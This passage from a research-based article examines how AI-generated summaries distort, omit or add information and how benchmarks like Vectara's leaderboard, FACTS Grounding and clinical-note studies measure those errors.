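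Ding and colleagues labeled fewer than 1% of their sentences ambiguous in this way. They used different texts and had a separate category for sentences that depend on outside knowledge, so the share of sentences labeled ambiguous depends partly on the rules. Their rules also let a summary state the contents of a clearly attributed quotation as fact. "The roof will last another ten years" could therefore pass if the pool report quoted Ms. Shah by name. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses a stricter checklist, which tests whether the summary keeps each claim attributed to the person or study it came from. A council deciding whether to pay for a new roof needs the stricter rule, because the claim's reliability depends on whether Ms. Shah is an engineer or the person trying to sell the building.

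Judgments of certainty vary even more. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two texts sounded more certain, their agreement was only modestly better than chance. Some readers take "the results suggest" as a real warning, while others take it as a polite formula. In practice, a change matters if it could lead the reader to act differently. A manager who reads that the leak "comes from" the old filter may buy a new one without testing the old one first. Nobody would act differently on reading "chilly" instead of "too cold".

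### Why distortions are hard to notice

A distorted sentence usually has the right names, the right topic and most of the right words. If the manager searches the pool report for "filter", they will find a sentence about the leak and the old filter, which seems to confirm the summary. They could easily stop there without noticing the "may". A search is more likely to expose an invented fact, because it may find nothing.

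Automatic comparisons can fail for the same reason. Du and colleagues scored their models' output with BERTScore, a common measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. The scores stayed around 82% with and without the instruction to preserve hedges, although the instruction made a large difference to how many hedges the models kept. Koupaee and colleagues report that fluent writing often misleads AI models used to check summaries.

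A distorted summary can also be more appealing than an accurate one. In Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters says that generalization "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one realizes the meaning has changed. A short, definite statement is easier to remember and act on than one with three conditions, especially for a non-specialist. A patient who reads "you have pneumonia" has little reason to suspect that the doctor wrote "possible pneumonia". When Du and colleagues had the models rewrite the clinical documents in plain language for patients, with no specific instruction about hedges, only 34% to 39% of the findings that remained kept their original degree of certainty.

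## What summaries leave out

An omission is an error only if the missing item would have changed what the reader does. In the footbridge example, the limit of ten people mattered to the officer deciding about the charity walk but would not have mattered to an accountant interested in the repair budget.

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) apply much the same test to notes that a model writes from medical consultations. Their reviewers called an omission "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Of the 1,712 relevant sentences missing from the notes, 286 (about one in six) were major omissions.

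A fact's importance can also change for the same reader. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient with fatigue and dizziness who mentions a trip to the mountains of Vermont. Her doctor doesn't need to know about the trip unless the doctor begins to suspect Lyme disease, an infection spread by ticks. A summary written before then may well leave the trip out.

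Experts also disagree about which omissions are important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarize 25 hospital stays and used a program to pick out ten possible omissions from each summary. Two doctors then reviewed them independently. At least one doctor judged 141 of the 250 to be clinically meaningful omissions, but both did so for only 71. Any count of omissions therefore depends heavily on who reviews them. Still, 24 of the 25 summaries had at least one omission that both doctors judged clinically meaningful.

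### Why faithfulness scores miss omissions

Because a faithfulness check looks only at statements in the summary, a check for omissions has to start from the source. Let *N* be the set of facts in the source that the reader needs:

faithfulness = supported statements in the summary ÷ all statements in the summary

coverage = facts in *N* that the summary contains ÷ all facts in *N*

A very short summary can be completely faithful to its source and still leave out everything the reader needs. For example, "An engineer inspected the Mill Lane footbridge on 4 March" is faithful to the inspection report but doesn't help the officer who has to decide about the charity walk. Some tests guard against this, and the benchmark FACTS Grounding disqualifies evasive answers.

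Coverage is harder to measure because *N* depends on the reader, so neither text contains it. This may be why researchers have paid less attention to coverage. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter (2026) reports searching the papers from ACL 2025, a leading language-technology conference, and finding 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission".

Automatic tools also have difficulty detecting omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested eight existing methods on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, built so that one summary in each pair included a particular fact and the other left it out. The best method scored 0.640 at telling them apart, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, though several of the eight were simplified versions. The paper's own method changes the fact in the source, for example from "three quarters" to "two thirds", and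 measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. The probability should fall more if the summary reports the fact. This method scored 0.764 to 0.825, but only 0.591 to 0.624 after a correction for the effect of rewording the source.

Coverage is easier to measure when someone has already decided what matters. Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, used 1,049 Canadian court cases in which annotators had marked the legal issues, reasons and conclusions. They broke the most important of these passages into single facts and used a judge model to check for each fact in summaries by eight small open models. The largest, Qwen 2.5 14B, left out 28.7% of the facts and misstated 3.1%. The weakest left out 46.9%. Checking only whether the summaries were faithful would have missed most of their faults.

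Summaries written by people covered about 98% of the facts at lengths similar to the models' summaries. Elaraby and Litman treat that score as an upper limit, so it is not a fair target for the models. In a sample of 100 cases, the models covered conclusions better than issues or reasons, so their summaries are more useful to someone who wants to know the outcome than to a lawyer who needs the reasoning.

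### The middle of a long document

A fact's position in the source can affect whether the summary includes it and whether it is reported correctly. Earlier research had found that models often use material in the middle of a long input poorly. In *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in summaries by eight models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. They used six datasets of news articles, research papers and other long inputs, with average input lengths ranging from about 800 to 88,000 words. Most inputs were either five documents or one paper split into five sections.

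The researchers used a small checking model, MiniCheck, to score every summary sentence against each document, then assigned the sentence to the document that supported it best. In four of the six datasets, sentences about the middle documents were generally less faithful than those about the first and last. This result concerns mistakes rather than omissions. In a separate analysis of coverage, the summaries drew either more on the beginning and end than on the middle, or mainly on the beginning.

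Wan and colleagues then moved the most important documents, those most similar to a reference summary, to different places in GPT-4o's input. The table shows how faithful the resulting summaries were, in percent.

| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scientific papers | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| Medical papers | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
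| News (MultiNews) | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| Sets of scientific texts (MultiXScience) | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| Sets of 100 documents (SummHay) | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

The results from Wan and colleagues show that order matters, sometimes a great deal, but they don't give users a reliable rule for where to put important material. Wan and colleagues conclude that the middle is the worst place because moving important material there changed the score most, by 4.3 points on average. That average measures the size of the change, whether the score went up or down. For both kinds of research paper, the middle was the best place, though only by a point or two. With 100 documents, the score was 21.9 points higher when the important material was at the end than when it was at the beginning.

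The remedies they tried did not work well. Asking GPT-4o to focus on the middle made it more faithful there in only two of five datasets. Summarizing each document separately and merging the results lowered faithfulness in all five, although Yang and colleagues had found that a similar method reduced errors at the end of long summaries.

The models also covered later arguments less well in the court cases, but the correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.21). The order of the source documents can also bias a summary without making it false. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 40 sets of three news articles on abortion, in all six possible orders. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. The summaries were closer in meaning to whichever article came first, even though the prompt asked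 for a neutral overview that represented all sides fairly. Position accounted for only about 4% to 7% of the variation in similarity and had no significant effect on the score for factual consistency.

Newer models seem to have less trouble with position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the answer to a question in one of 20 documents and found that GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 points depending on where that document appeared. They describe models that reason at length before answering as nearly immune. But the effect may be larger when a user simply asks for a summary, because the model then has to select what is important without a question to guide it.

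### Measuring omissions by their consequences

A simple count treats the loss of a symptom and the loss of a holiday anecdote alike. MED-OMIT, the method that Schumacher and colleagues developed, weighs each missing fact by its bearing on a diagnosis. It applies to summaries of conversations between patients and doctors, and GPT-4 carries out each step:

1. It lists the facts in the conversation and marks those that are wholly or partly missing from the summary.
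2. It lists up to ten diagnoses that the conversation might support.
3. It rates each fact as critical to the diagnosis (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).
4. For each diagnosis, it groups the facts that point to the same underlying process in the body. A fact in a group of *n* gets 1/*n* points.

Each missing fact *f* counts for the higher of its importance *i* and its best group score *u*, and the total for the summary is:

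*W* = Σ max(*i*_f, *u*_f)

The fourth step gives a fact more weight when few others point to the same condition. A patient's love of iceberg lettuce would normally be worth 0.1, but it is worth 1 if it is the only evidence for an infection with *Listeria*, a bacterium found in food. Pain and swelling in the same place both point to inflammation, so if no other fact does, each gets 0.5 from this step. Losing one of them does less harm because the doctor can still suspect inflammation from the other.

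The summary for the patient who went to Vermont left out five facts, which together counted for 1.8. Her low hemoglobin, a likely cause of fatigue, made up more than half of that, at 1. Her slightly reduced heart function counted for 0.5, and the trip, two cheeseburgers and her lack of breathing trouble counted for 0.1 each.

In tests on 118 conversations, GPT-4's summaries left out an average of 3.72 facts, with a total importance weight of 2.41. Summaries by Llama 2 70B, the worst of the eight models, left out 9.82, with a weight of 6.45. The average weight per missing fact was about 0.65 for both models and almost the same for the other six. The better models left out fewer facts, but the facts they left out were about as important on average.

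Three doctors checked 330 of GPT-4's judgments. They agreed with it 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating before giving their own. GPT-4 also graded its own summaries, which may have raised its score.

*DistillNote* (Oss Boll, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) measures omissions without listing any facts. Its premise is that if a summary keeps what matters, a model should be able to predict a patient's diagnosis from it about as well as from the full text. The researchers had three open models summarize 64,734 hospital admission notes in three ways: in one step, as four separate summaries joined together, and as a short "distilled" summary of those four. They then trained the same models to predict heart failure from either the full note or one kind of summary. The score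 below is the chance that a predictor rates a random patient with heart failure as more likely to have it than a random patient without it.

| Text given to the predictor | Average words | Average score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full note | 412 | 0.939 |
| One-step summary | 262 | 0.927 |
| Four summaries joined | 195 | 0.921 |
| Distilled summary | 87 | 0.900 |

Oss Boll and colleagues emphasize how little the score fell, and keeping most of the signal in about a fifth of the words is impressive. But the share of pairs that the predictors ranked wrongly rose by nearly two-thirds, from 6.1% to 10.0%. The loss also depended on the model. With distilled summaries, Phi-4 scored only 0.873, while the other two stayed above 0.91.

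This method scales to thousands of summaries, but it detects only omissions that affect the chosen outcome. A summary could keep every sign of heart failure and drop a penicillin allergy without losing any points. MED-OMIT is broader because it covers up to ten diagnoses, but it could still give a low weight to an allergy that doesn't affect the diagnosis, even though the allergy affects the choice of drug.

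### Covering enough without adding anything

A model can avoid insertions by writing very little. Each additional statement may cover something the reader needs, but it may also be wrong. If each statement had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a five-statement summary would contain at least one error about 10% of the time, and a twenty-statement summary about 33% of the time.

The DistillNote results show this trade-off. A judge model rated the distilled summaries highest for factual accuracy, but they were the worst for predicting heart failure. Two clinicians preferred the longer one-step summaries to the distilled ones in 9 of 12 comparisons, both for relevance and for usefulness in making decisions.

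It would seem to follow that telling a model to add nothing makes it leave more out, but the evidence for this is thin. Asgari and colleagues tried a series of prompts on the same 25 consultations. A change from their first prompt to their eighth reduced omissions and slightly increased hallucinations, mostly minor ones, which looks like a trade-off. But the eighth prompt did better than the third on both counts:

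| Errors in 25 notes | Third prompt | Eighth prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 |

Both prompts forbade the model to add anything that wasn't in the transcript. The third also told it that every decision was "life or death". The eighth dropped that warning and gave much more detail about what to include, such as quantities, drug allergies and the absence of important symptoms. When another prompt had the model extract the facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. The numbers are small and the prompts differed in several ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the ban on additions. It does show that the two kinds of error can rise and fall together. Roig's results likewise suggest that a model can find more information without also inventing more.

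The trade-off is also easier to manage when the prompt states what the reader needs. The footbridge officer could ask for a summary that includes any limits on the bridge's use. The request should also allow the answer "not mentioned", as the third and eighth prompts from Asgari and colleagues did, so that the model can give that answer instead of inventing a limit.

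## How error rates are measured and what current models score

A simple formula converts an error rate per statement into one per summary. If a share *p* of statements is wrong, and errors occur independently of each other, the chance that a summary of *n* statements contains at least one error is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that one statement is right, and (1 − *p*)ⁿ is the chance that all *n* are. In the medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination. At that rate, a 20-sentence note has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.9853²⁰) of containing at least one. A doctor who heard only the 1.47% figure might mistake it for the share of notes that contain a hallucination.

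The formula overestimates the share of notes with errors when errors cluster. At an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, 100 notes of 20 sentences would have about 29 wrong sentences. If errors were independent, they would be spread over about 26 notes. If they always came in threes, only about 10 notes would have any, and all of them could fit in two notes. The share of notes with errors must be between *p* and *n* × *p*, which here is 1.47% to 29.4%.

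Errors cluster partly because some documents are harder to summarize than others. Suppose half the documents are easy and half are hard, with errors in 0.2% of summary sentences for the easy ones and 2.74% for the hard ones. The average is still 1.47%, and the share of 20-sentence summaries with an error falls only slightly, to about 23%. But that share is 4% for easy documents and 43% for hard ones, so someone with a hard document can learn very little from the average.

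### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's own documents, has ranked models by the faithfulness of their summaries since 2023. The test works like this:

1. The model receives a passage and a prompt to summarize it using only the information in it. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits the summary to 20% of the passage's length. A model that can't summarize the passage should reply with a fixed sentence.
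2. A program called HHEM compares the summary with the passage and gives it a score from 0 (unfaithful) to 1 (faithful).
3. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
4. The model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals don't count, but Vectara reports separately how often each model produced a summary.

HHEM is a classifier, a small model trained only for this task. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* argues that a classifier is faster and cheaper than a general language model, and avoids the "echo chamber" of one language model grading another.

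The rate counts summaries, so one with a single invented detail counts as much as one that is mostly invented. It also ignores omissions, so a model could get a perfect score by copying out a sentence or two of each passage, as *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges. A model could also improve its rate by refusing the difficult passages, which is why Vectara's main chart includes only models that summarized at least 95% of all the passages.

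For its first two years, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* tested models on 1,000 short texts from sources such as the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia. The median length was about 217 words, and a quarter of the texts had 42 words or fewer. By August 2025 the best models had hallucination rates below 1%. These rates are limited evidence that summarizing is safe in practice, because many of the texts were so short that hardly anyone would need a summary of them.

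In November 2025 Vectara introduced a new set of over 7,700 texts, partly because the best models had nearly equal scores on the old ranking. The new texts run up to 32,000 tokens and cover fields such as law, medicine and finance. About half are complex, such as a page from a technical manual on how a chip's pins determine the way a device starts up. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro, then just released, was at 13.6%. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex texts.

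Error rates of 10% per summary and 1.47% per sentence are closer than they look. By the formula above, if 1.47% of sentences contain an error, a seven-sentence summary has about a 10% chance of containing at least one.

The new texts are harder, but Vectara also changed the prompt and now uses the commercial version of HHEM, whereas Tamber and colleagues describe the old leaderboard as using the free version. The rise in error rates between the two sets therefore can't be explained entirely by the harder texts, and it doesn't mean that models got worse.

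Vectara has a commercial interest in these results. It sells HHEM and a tool that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both to readers. High error rates in famous models are good advertising for these products. But Vectara researchers also helped write the study by Tamber and colleagues, which exposes serious weaknesses in HHEM. A bigger problem is that Vectara keeps the texts private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

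### FACTS Grounding

Google's benchmark FACTS Grounding is harder to pass. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes its second version. People wrote the requests, each of which comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Some requests are for summaries, and others are for answers to questions or rewrites of the document.

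Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then assess each answer. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim in it that needs support. The judges also fail evasive answers, such as replying that wind energy is clean but "has some challenges too" when the user asked for its main advantages and disadvantages. A model's score is the average of the two judges' pass rates. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps some of the requests private, and the data-science site Kaggle runs the tests.

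The table shows scores from December 2025, most of them with a margin of error of about two points.

| Model | Answers passed (%) |
|---|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 |
| o3 | 36.2 |

GPT-5.2 had the highest score in March 2026, at 76.17%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI benchmarks. Models released since may do better, but newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.1 scored well below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro, so these scores are no reason to assume that the problem has gone away.

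GPT-5 failed about 30% of the time on FACTS Grounding, but this figure isn't comparable to its rate on Vectara's leaderboard. Many of the FACTS answers aren't summaries, and the two tests detect errors in different ways. FACTS also counts an evasive answer as a failure, while Vectara leaves refusals out. The tests even rank models differently, with Gemini 3 Pro within about five points of the top score on FACTS but outside Vectara's top 25.

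The choice of judges can change a model's score substantially. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the first version of the benchmark, the best model scored 83.6%. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* later listed 87.8% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the second version, which uses the same requests but new judges with slightly different instructions, these models score 74.2% and 69.9%. The tested versions of the models may have differed, but most of the drop of about 14 or 15 points probably comes from the judging.

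### How often the judges are wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested possible judges on 320 answers that people had already rated. Their published percentages imply that people found 252 grounded in the document and 68 ungrounded. The table gives the implied counts for the first version's three judges and the second version's two, each using the instructions from its version.

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers wrongly failed (of 252) |
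|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (second version) | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5 (second version) | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch far more ungrounded answers than the old ones, which helps explain the lower scores. But Gemini 2.5 Flash still missed about half of them, and both new judges failed more grounded answers than ungrounded ones. Passing every answer would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini and 72% for GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues sensibly chose their judges by a measure that gives grounded and ungrounded answers equal weight, so passing everything would have scored badly.

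Suppose that a share *r* of a model's answers is really wrong, that the judge catches a share *s* of the wrong answers, and that it also fails a share *f* of the right ones. The error rate that the judge reports is then:

*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*

When a model makes few mistakes, *r* is small, and the second term, false alarms, makes up most of the reported rate. The two new judges had an average *f* of 22%. If that held for every model, a model with perfectly grounded answers would score only about 78%, and GPT-5.2's 76.17% would be close to the maximum.

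The judges' mistakes can't be quite so uniform, though. At the same error rates, a model with no grounded answers would score about 42%, but o3 scored 36.2%, although disqualified answers may account for some of the difference. The calculation still shows that a FACTS score of 70% is poor evidence that 30% of a model's answers are ungrounded. FACTS scores may be better evidence of which models do worse, since false alarms affect all of them.

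Language models used as judges also tend to score their own output higher, so FACTS uses two judges from different companies. The top four models in the table come from those two companies. Bias in the judges could explain this, but GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1 and o3 also come from one of those companies and scored below Claude and Grok.

HHEM's missed errors are probably a bigger worry than its false alarms, because no model could have a rate as low as 3.3% if HHEM often failed good summaries. Tamber and colleagues tested the free version of HHEM on four collections of summaries people had labeled. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries a detector passes and the share of unfaithful ones it catches. Guessing scores 50%.

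| Collection | HHEM (%) | GPT-4o as judge (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AggreFact (older summarizing systems) | 76.6 | 80.4 |
| RAGTruth | 64.4 | 85.1 |
| TofuEval (meetings) | 69.4 | 81.6 |
| FaithBench | 52.6 | 62.5 |

The GPT-4o figures are for the prompt that gave it its best average. HHEM did well for a model far smaller than GPT-4o. It did best on the older systems, whose errors may be more obvious than those of recent models. The commercial version may be better than the free one, but telling a true rate of 3% from one of 6% would still require an accurate detector.

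### Benign and questionable errors

Both detectors did worst on FaithBench, which is difficult by design. It uses the articles from Vectara's old set whose summaries caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors. HHEM and GPT-4o were among those detectors, so their results on FaithBench understate their general accuracy. The collection has 75 articles, each with summaries by ten models.

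People marked the unsupported passages in these summaries and gave each one of three labels. "Unwanted" means that the summary contradicts the article or adds something unsupported. "Benign" means that the addition isn't in the article but general knowledge supports it, and "questionable" means that the case is unclear. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most serious label on which a majority of annotators agreed:

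| Label | Summaries (of 750) |
|---|---:|
| Unwanted | 396 |
| Questionable | 67 |
| Benign | 84 |
| Faithful | 203 |

The error rate for these summaries is 53% if only unwanted errors count and 73% if all three kinds do. Neither figure is a good guide to ordinary documents, because the articles were so difficult, but the 20-point gap shows how much the rate depends on which errors are counted. That choice also changed the ranking of the ten models based on human labels. The higher figure is the right one for someone who will make claims about the document itself.

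Tamber and colleagues also built a detector, FaithJudge, which gives a judge model the other nine summaries of the same article, along with the errors people marked in them and their reasons. These examples show which mistakes the article tends to provoke. With the reasoning model o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge reached 84% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best method without such examples. It still passed 74 of the 396 unwanted summaries and failed 27 of the 203 faithful ones. It also passed 50 of the 84 benign ones, so it is unreliable under a strict rule that fails those too.

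Better error detection changes the ranking of models. Compared with a ranking of ten models by human labels that counted all three kinds of error, Vectara's leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order and FaithJudge put six. The comparison somewhat favors FaithJudge because it judged the same articles as the people did. Still, a slightly lower error rate on the leaderboard is a weak reason to choose one model over another.

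FaithJudge can evaluate a summary only after people have labeled several other summaries of the same article. This works for a benchmark with a fixed set of texts but is impractical for a lawyer checking a summary of a new contract.

### Whether people apply the strict rule

All these tests treat human labels as the truth. The strict rule is that one unsupported sentence fails a summary, but people who give a whole summary a single label may not follow it. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether they instead pass summaries in which most sentences are faithful.

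The researchers had five open models label each sentence in four collections of summaries as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then combined each summary's labels in two ways. The minimum follows the strict rule, since a single 0 makes the whole summary 0. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one unfaithful sentence gets 0.67. They then measured which of the two correlated better with the collection's label for the whole summary.

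The mean correlated better than the minimum for all five models in two collections, HaluEval and the part of AggreFact that excludes CNN and Daily Mail news. For the largest model, Qwen3 32B, the correlation on HaluEval was 0.47 for the mean and 0.39 for the minimum. In the other two collections, the mean did better for only three of the five models, and most of the differences were small.

The models' mistakes alone could produce a result that favors the mean, because wrongly flagging one sentence in a faithful summary changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but hardly changes the mean. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the models could make before this became a problem. They then had a person label 492 sentences, and found that all five models made fewer than that limit. Qwen3 32B disagreed with the person on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the collection.

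More direct evidence comes from summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models flagged an unsupported sentence. These made up 2% to 40% of the summaries labeled faithful, depending on the collection. A person reviewed up to 25 of them from each collection and confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unfaithful. Some of the errors were ordinary insertions and overstatements, while others were stray website text, such as navigation menus. The review was small, but the confirmed sentences shouldn't have passed under any strict reading.

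If people often overlook a single bad sentence, error rates from whole-summary labels are too low. Tests of judges also become less reliable, because a judge loses points for catching an error that people missed. Developers who choose the judge that agrees best with people may therefore end up with a lenient one. In the FACTS test, some of the 69 answers that people labeled grounded but GPT-5 failed may have had real errors. FaithBench is probably less exposed to this problem, because its annotators had to mark the particular passages that were wrong.

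### Are reasoning models less faithful?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and programming. Whether it makes their summaries worse came into dispute in early 2025, when Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared two reasoning models with similar models that answer directly. It tested them on the old set of short texts and scored the summaries with HHEM and with pairs of the three judge models from the first version of FACTS. The figures are hallucination rates in percent.

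| Detector | DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | o1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HHEM | 14.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.37 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.09 | 1.99 | 0.90 | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.89 | 2.69 | 1.39 | 1.89 |

o1 scored as less faithful than GPT-4o on HHEM, but more faithful with every pair of judge models. The differences were five to nine summaries in a thousand, so they could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 by every method, but its error rate was nearly four times V3's on HHEM and only about one and a half times V3's with the judge models.

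Vectara's follow-up, *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, largely explains this gap. Five people examined 50 pairs of summaries of the same texts, chosen because HHEM had passed one and failed the other. They found hallucinations in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. The hallucinations were benign in 33 of R1's summaries and 7 of V3's, which leaves 13 summaries from R1 and 12 from V3 with more serious ones. In this sample, R1 was less faithful than V3 almost entirely because it added more true information that wasn't in the texts.

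R1, for example, described a Korean television show as "South Korean" when the text gave only its title and hosts. When summarizing a news report on a police raid, it changed "plants" to "cannabis". Most readers would welcome the first addition. The second is riskier, even if it was correct, because a reader could think the claim was in the report, which concerned a man under arrest.

Judge models did not flag most of these additions as errors, so much of the dispute about R1 is over whether a true addition counts as one. With a simple prompt, a judge model agreed with the human annotators on only 14% of R1's summaries, while HHEM agreed with them on 88%. Telling the judge model to check each summary sentence by sentence raised its agreement to 78%. For V3, whose summaries had fewer benign additions, HHEM agreed with the annotators 70% of the time and the judge models 62% to 67%.

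Vectara also tested whether the reasoning itself caused the problem. V3's hallucination rate fell from 3.9% to 3.3% when it received R1's reasoning along with the text, and to 1.5% when Vectara instead prompted it to think step by step. R1's tendency to add information therefore probably comes from some other part of its training.

Later rankings don't show a consistent pattern either. Several reasoning models had rates above 10% on Vectara's new set, but on FACTS Grounding one reasoning model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was at the top of the table and another, o3, was at the bottom. Such rankings compare models that differ in many ways besides reasoning. The experiment with V3 is more informative because it compares a model with itself, though it used short texts and HHEM as the only detector. When Zahraei and colleagues tested models on contradicting documents, asking for reasoning first did not reliably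 help.

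## Clinical notes and patient records

Doctors use AI models for two kinds of summary. The first condenses a patient's record so that a doctor can catch up on it quickly. The second turns a recorded visit into a clinical note, which the doctor then signs. Tools for the second task are called AI scribes.

A patient's record is already text, but a scribe starts from a conversation. It transcribes the speech, and a language model writes the note from the transcript. A transcription error can therefore make the note wrong about the visit even if the note is faithful to the transcript. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes. One of them changed Cetraben, a skin cream, to cetirizine, an allergy drug, and replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Transcription probably caused at least the first error.

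One advantage of AI scribes is that the doctor who signs the note was at the visit and may remember it, whereas a doctor who asks for a summary of a long record usually hasn't read it.

### Summaries of existing records

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) took 100 random visits to a San Francisco emergency department. They had two models turn each doctor's note, typically about 800 words long, into a discharge summary, and told the models not to add any information. Two trainee emergency doctors then checked each summary against the note. They classed an error as a hallucination if the note didn't contain the correct information, and as an inaccuracy if it did. These categories correspond roughly to insertions and distortions.

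| Summaries with | GPT-3.5 Turbo (%) | GPT-4 (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| At least one inaccuracy | 36 | 10 |
| At least one hallucination | 64 | 42 |
| At least one omission | 50 | 47 |
| No error of any kind | 10 | 33 |

Both models date from 2023, so these figures are out of date. The study's design also inflated the number of hallucinations. The hospital had removed identifying details from the notes, and 15 of GPT-4's 48 hallucinations filled the gaps this left. Even without those 15, at least 27% of GPT-4's summaries would have contained a hallucination.

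More than half of the 48 were about what should happen after the patient went home. GPT-4 added specialist appointments that nobody had arranged, warnings about when to come back, and advice to keep taking the same medication. All of these are common in discharge summaries.

Most of the errors were minor. A senior doctor rated each one's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and the average was 0.57. Only three errors scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. In the worst one, GPT-4 filled a gap with a diagnosis of vertigo "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. Another summary left out a stroke alert that staff had raised, and a third left out a measurement of eye pressure.

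Hospitals have since built such summaries into their record systems. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors in San Diego tried a tool from Epic, a large supplier of medical record software. The doctors commented on 147 summaries, and two reviewers sorted the comments by subject. The reviewers counted 71 instances of praise for accurate or relevant content, 46 complaints about missing information, 20 about confusing information and 5 about hallucinations or other errors. One summary omitted that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered.

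The doctors commented on whatever they noticed, and nobody checked every summary against the record, so these numbers are not error rates. Omissions are harder to notice than insertions, so the true gap may be even wider than 46 to 5. On the other hand, the tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, including its own output. One doctor complained that this limited a summary to two notes. Emergency and primary-care doctors also had to share one prompt, although they need different things from a record.

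Current models accept far longer inputs but still omit important facts. Lin and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for nearly all the hospital stays they examined.

One of the five errors in San Diego concerned a patient with aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. According to the doctor's comment, the stenosis was "severe" in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. In their discussion, Kahl and colleagues describe the reverse, with "severe" in place of "moderate". The comment is the more direct evidence. The direction matters because a reader who mistakes severe stenosis for moderate may delay treatment, while the opposite mistake could lead to unnecessary treatment.

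### Notes written from recorded visits

Asgari and colleagues reported the lowest published error rate for AI-written notes. Fifty doctors checked 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Errors counted as "major" if they could affect the patient's care.

| Error | Sentences checked | Errors | Major | Minor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 | 107 |
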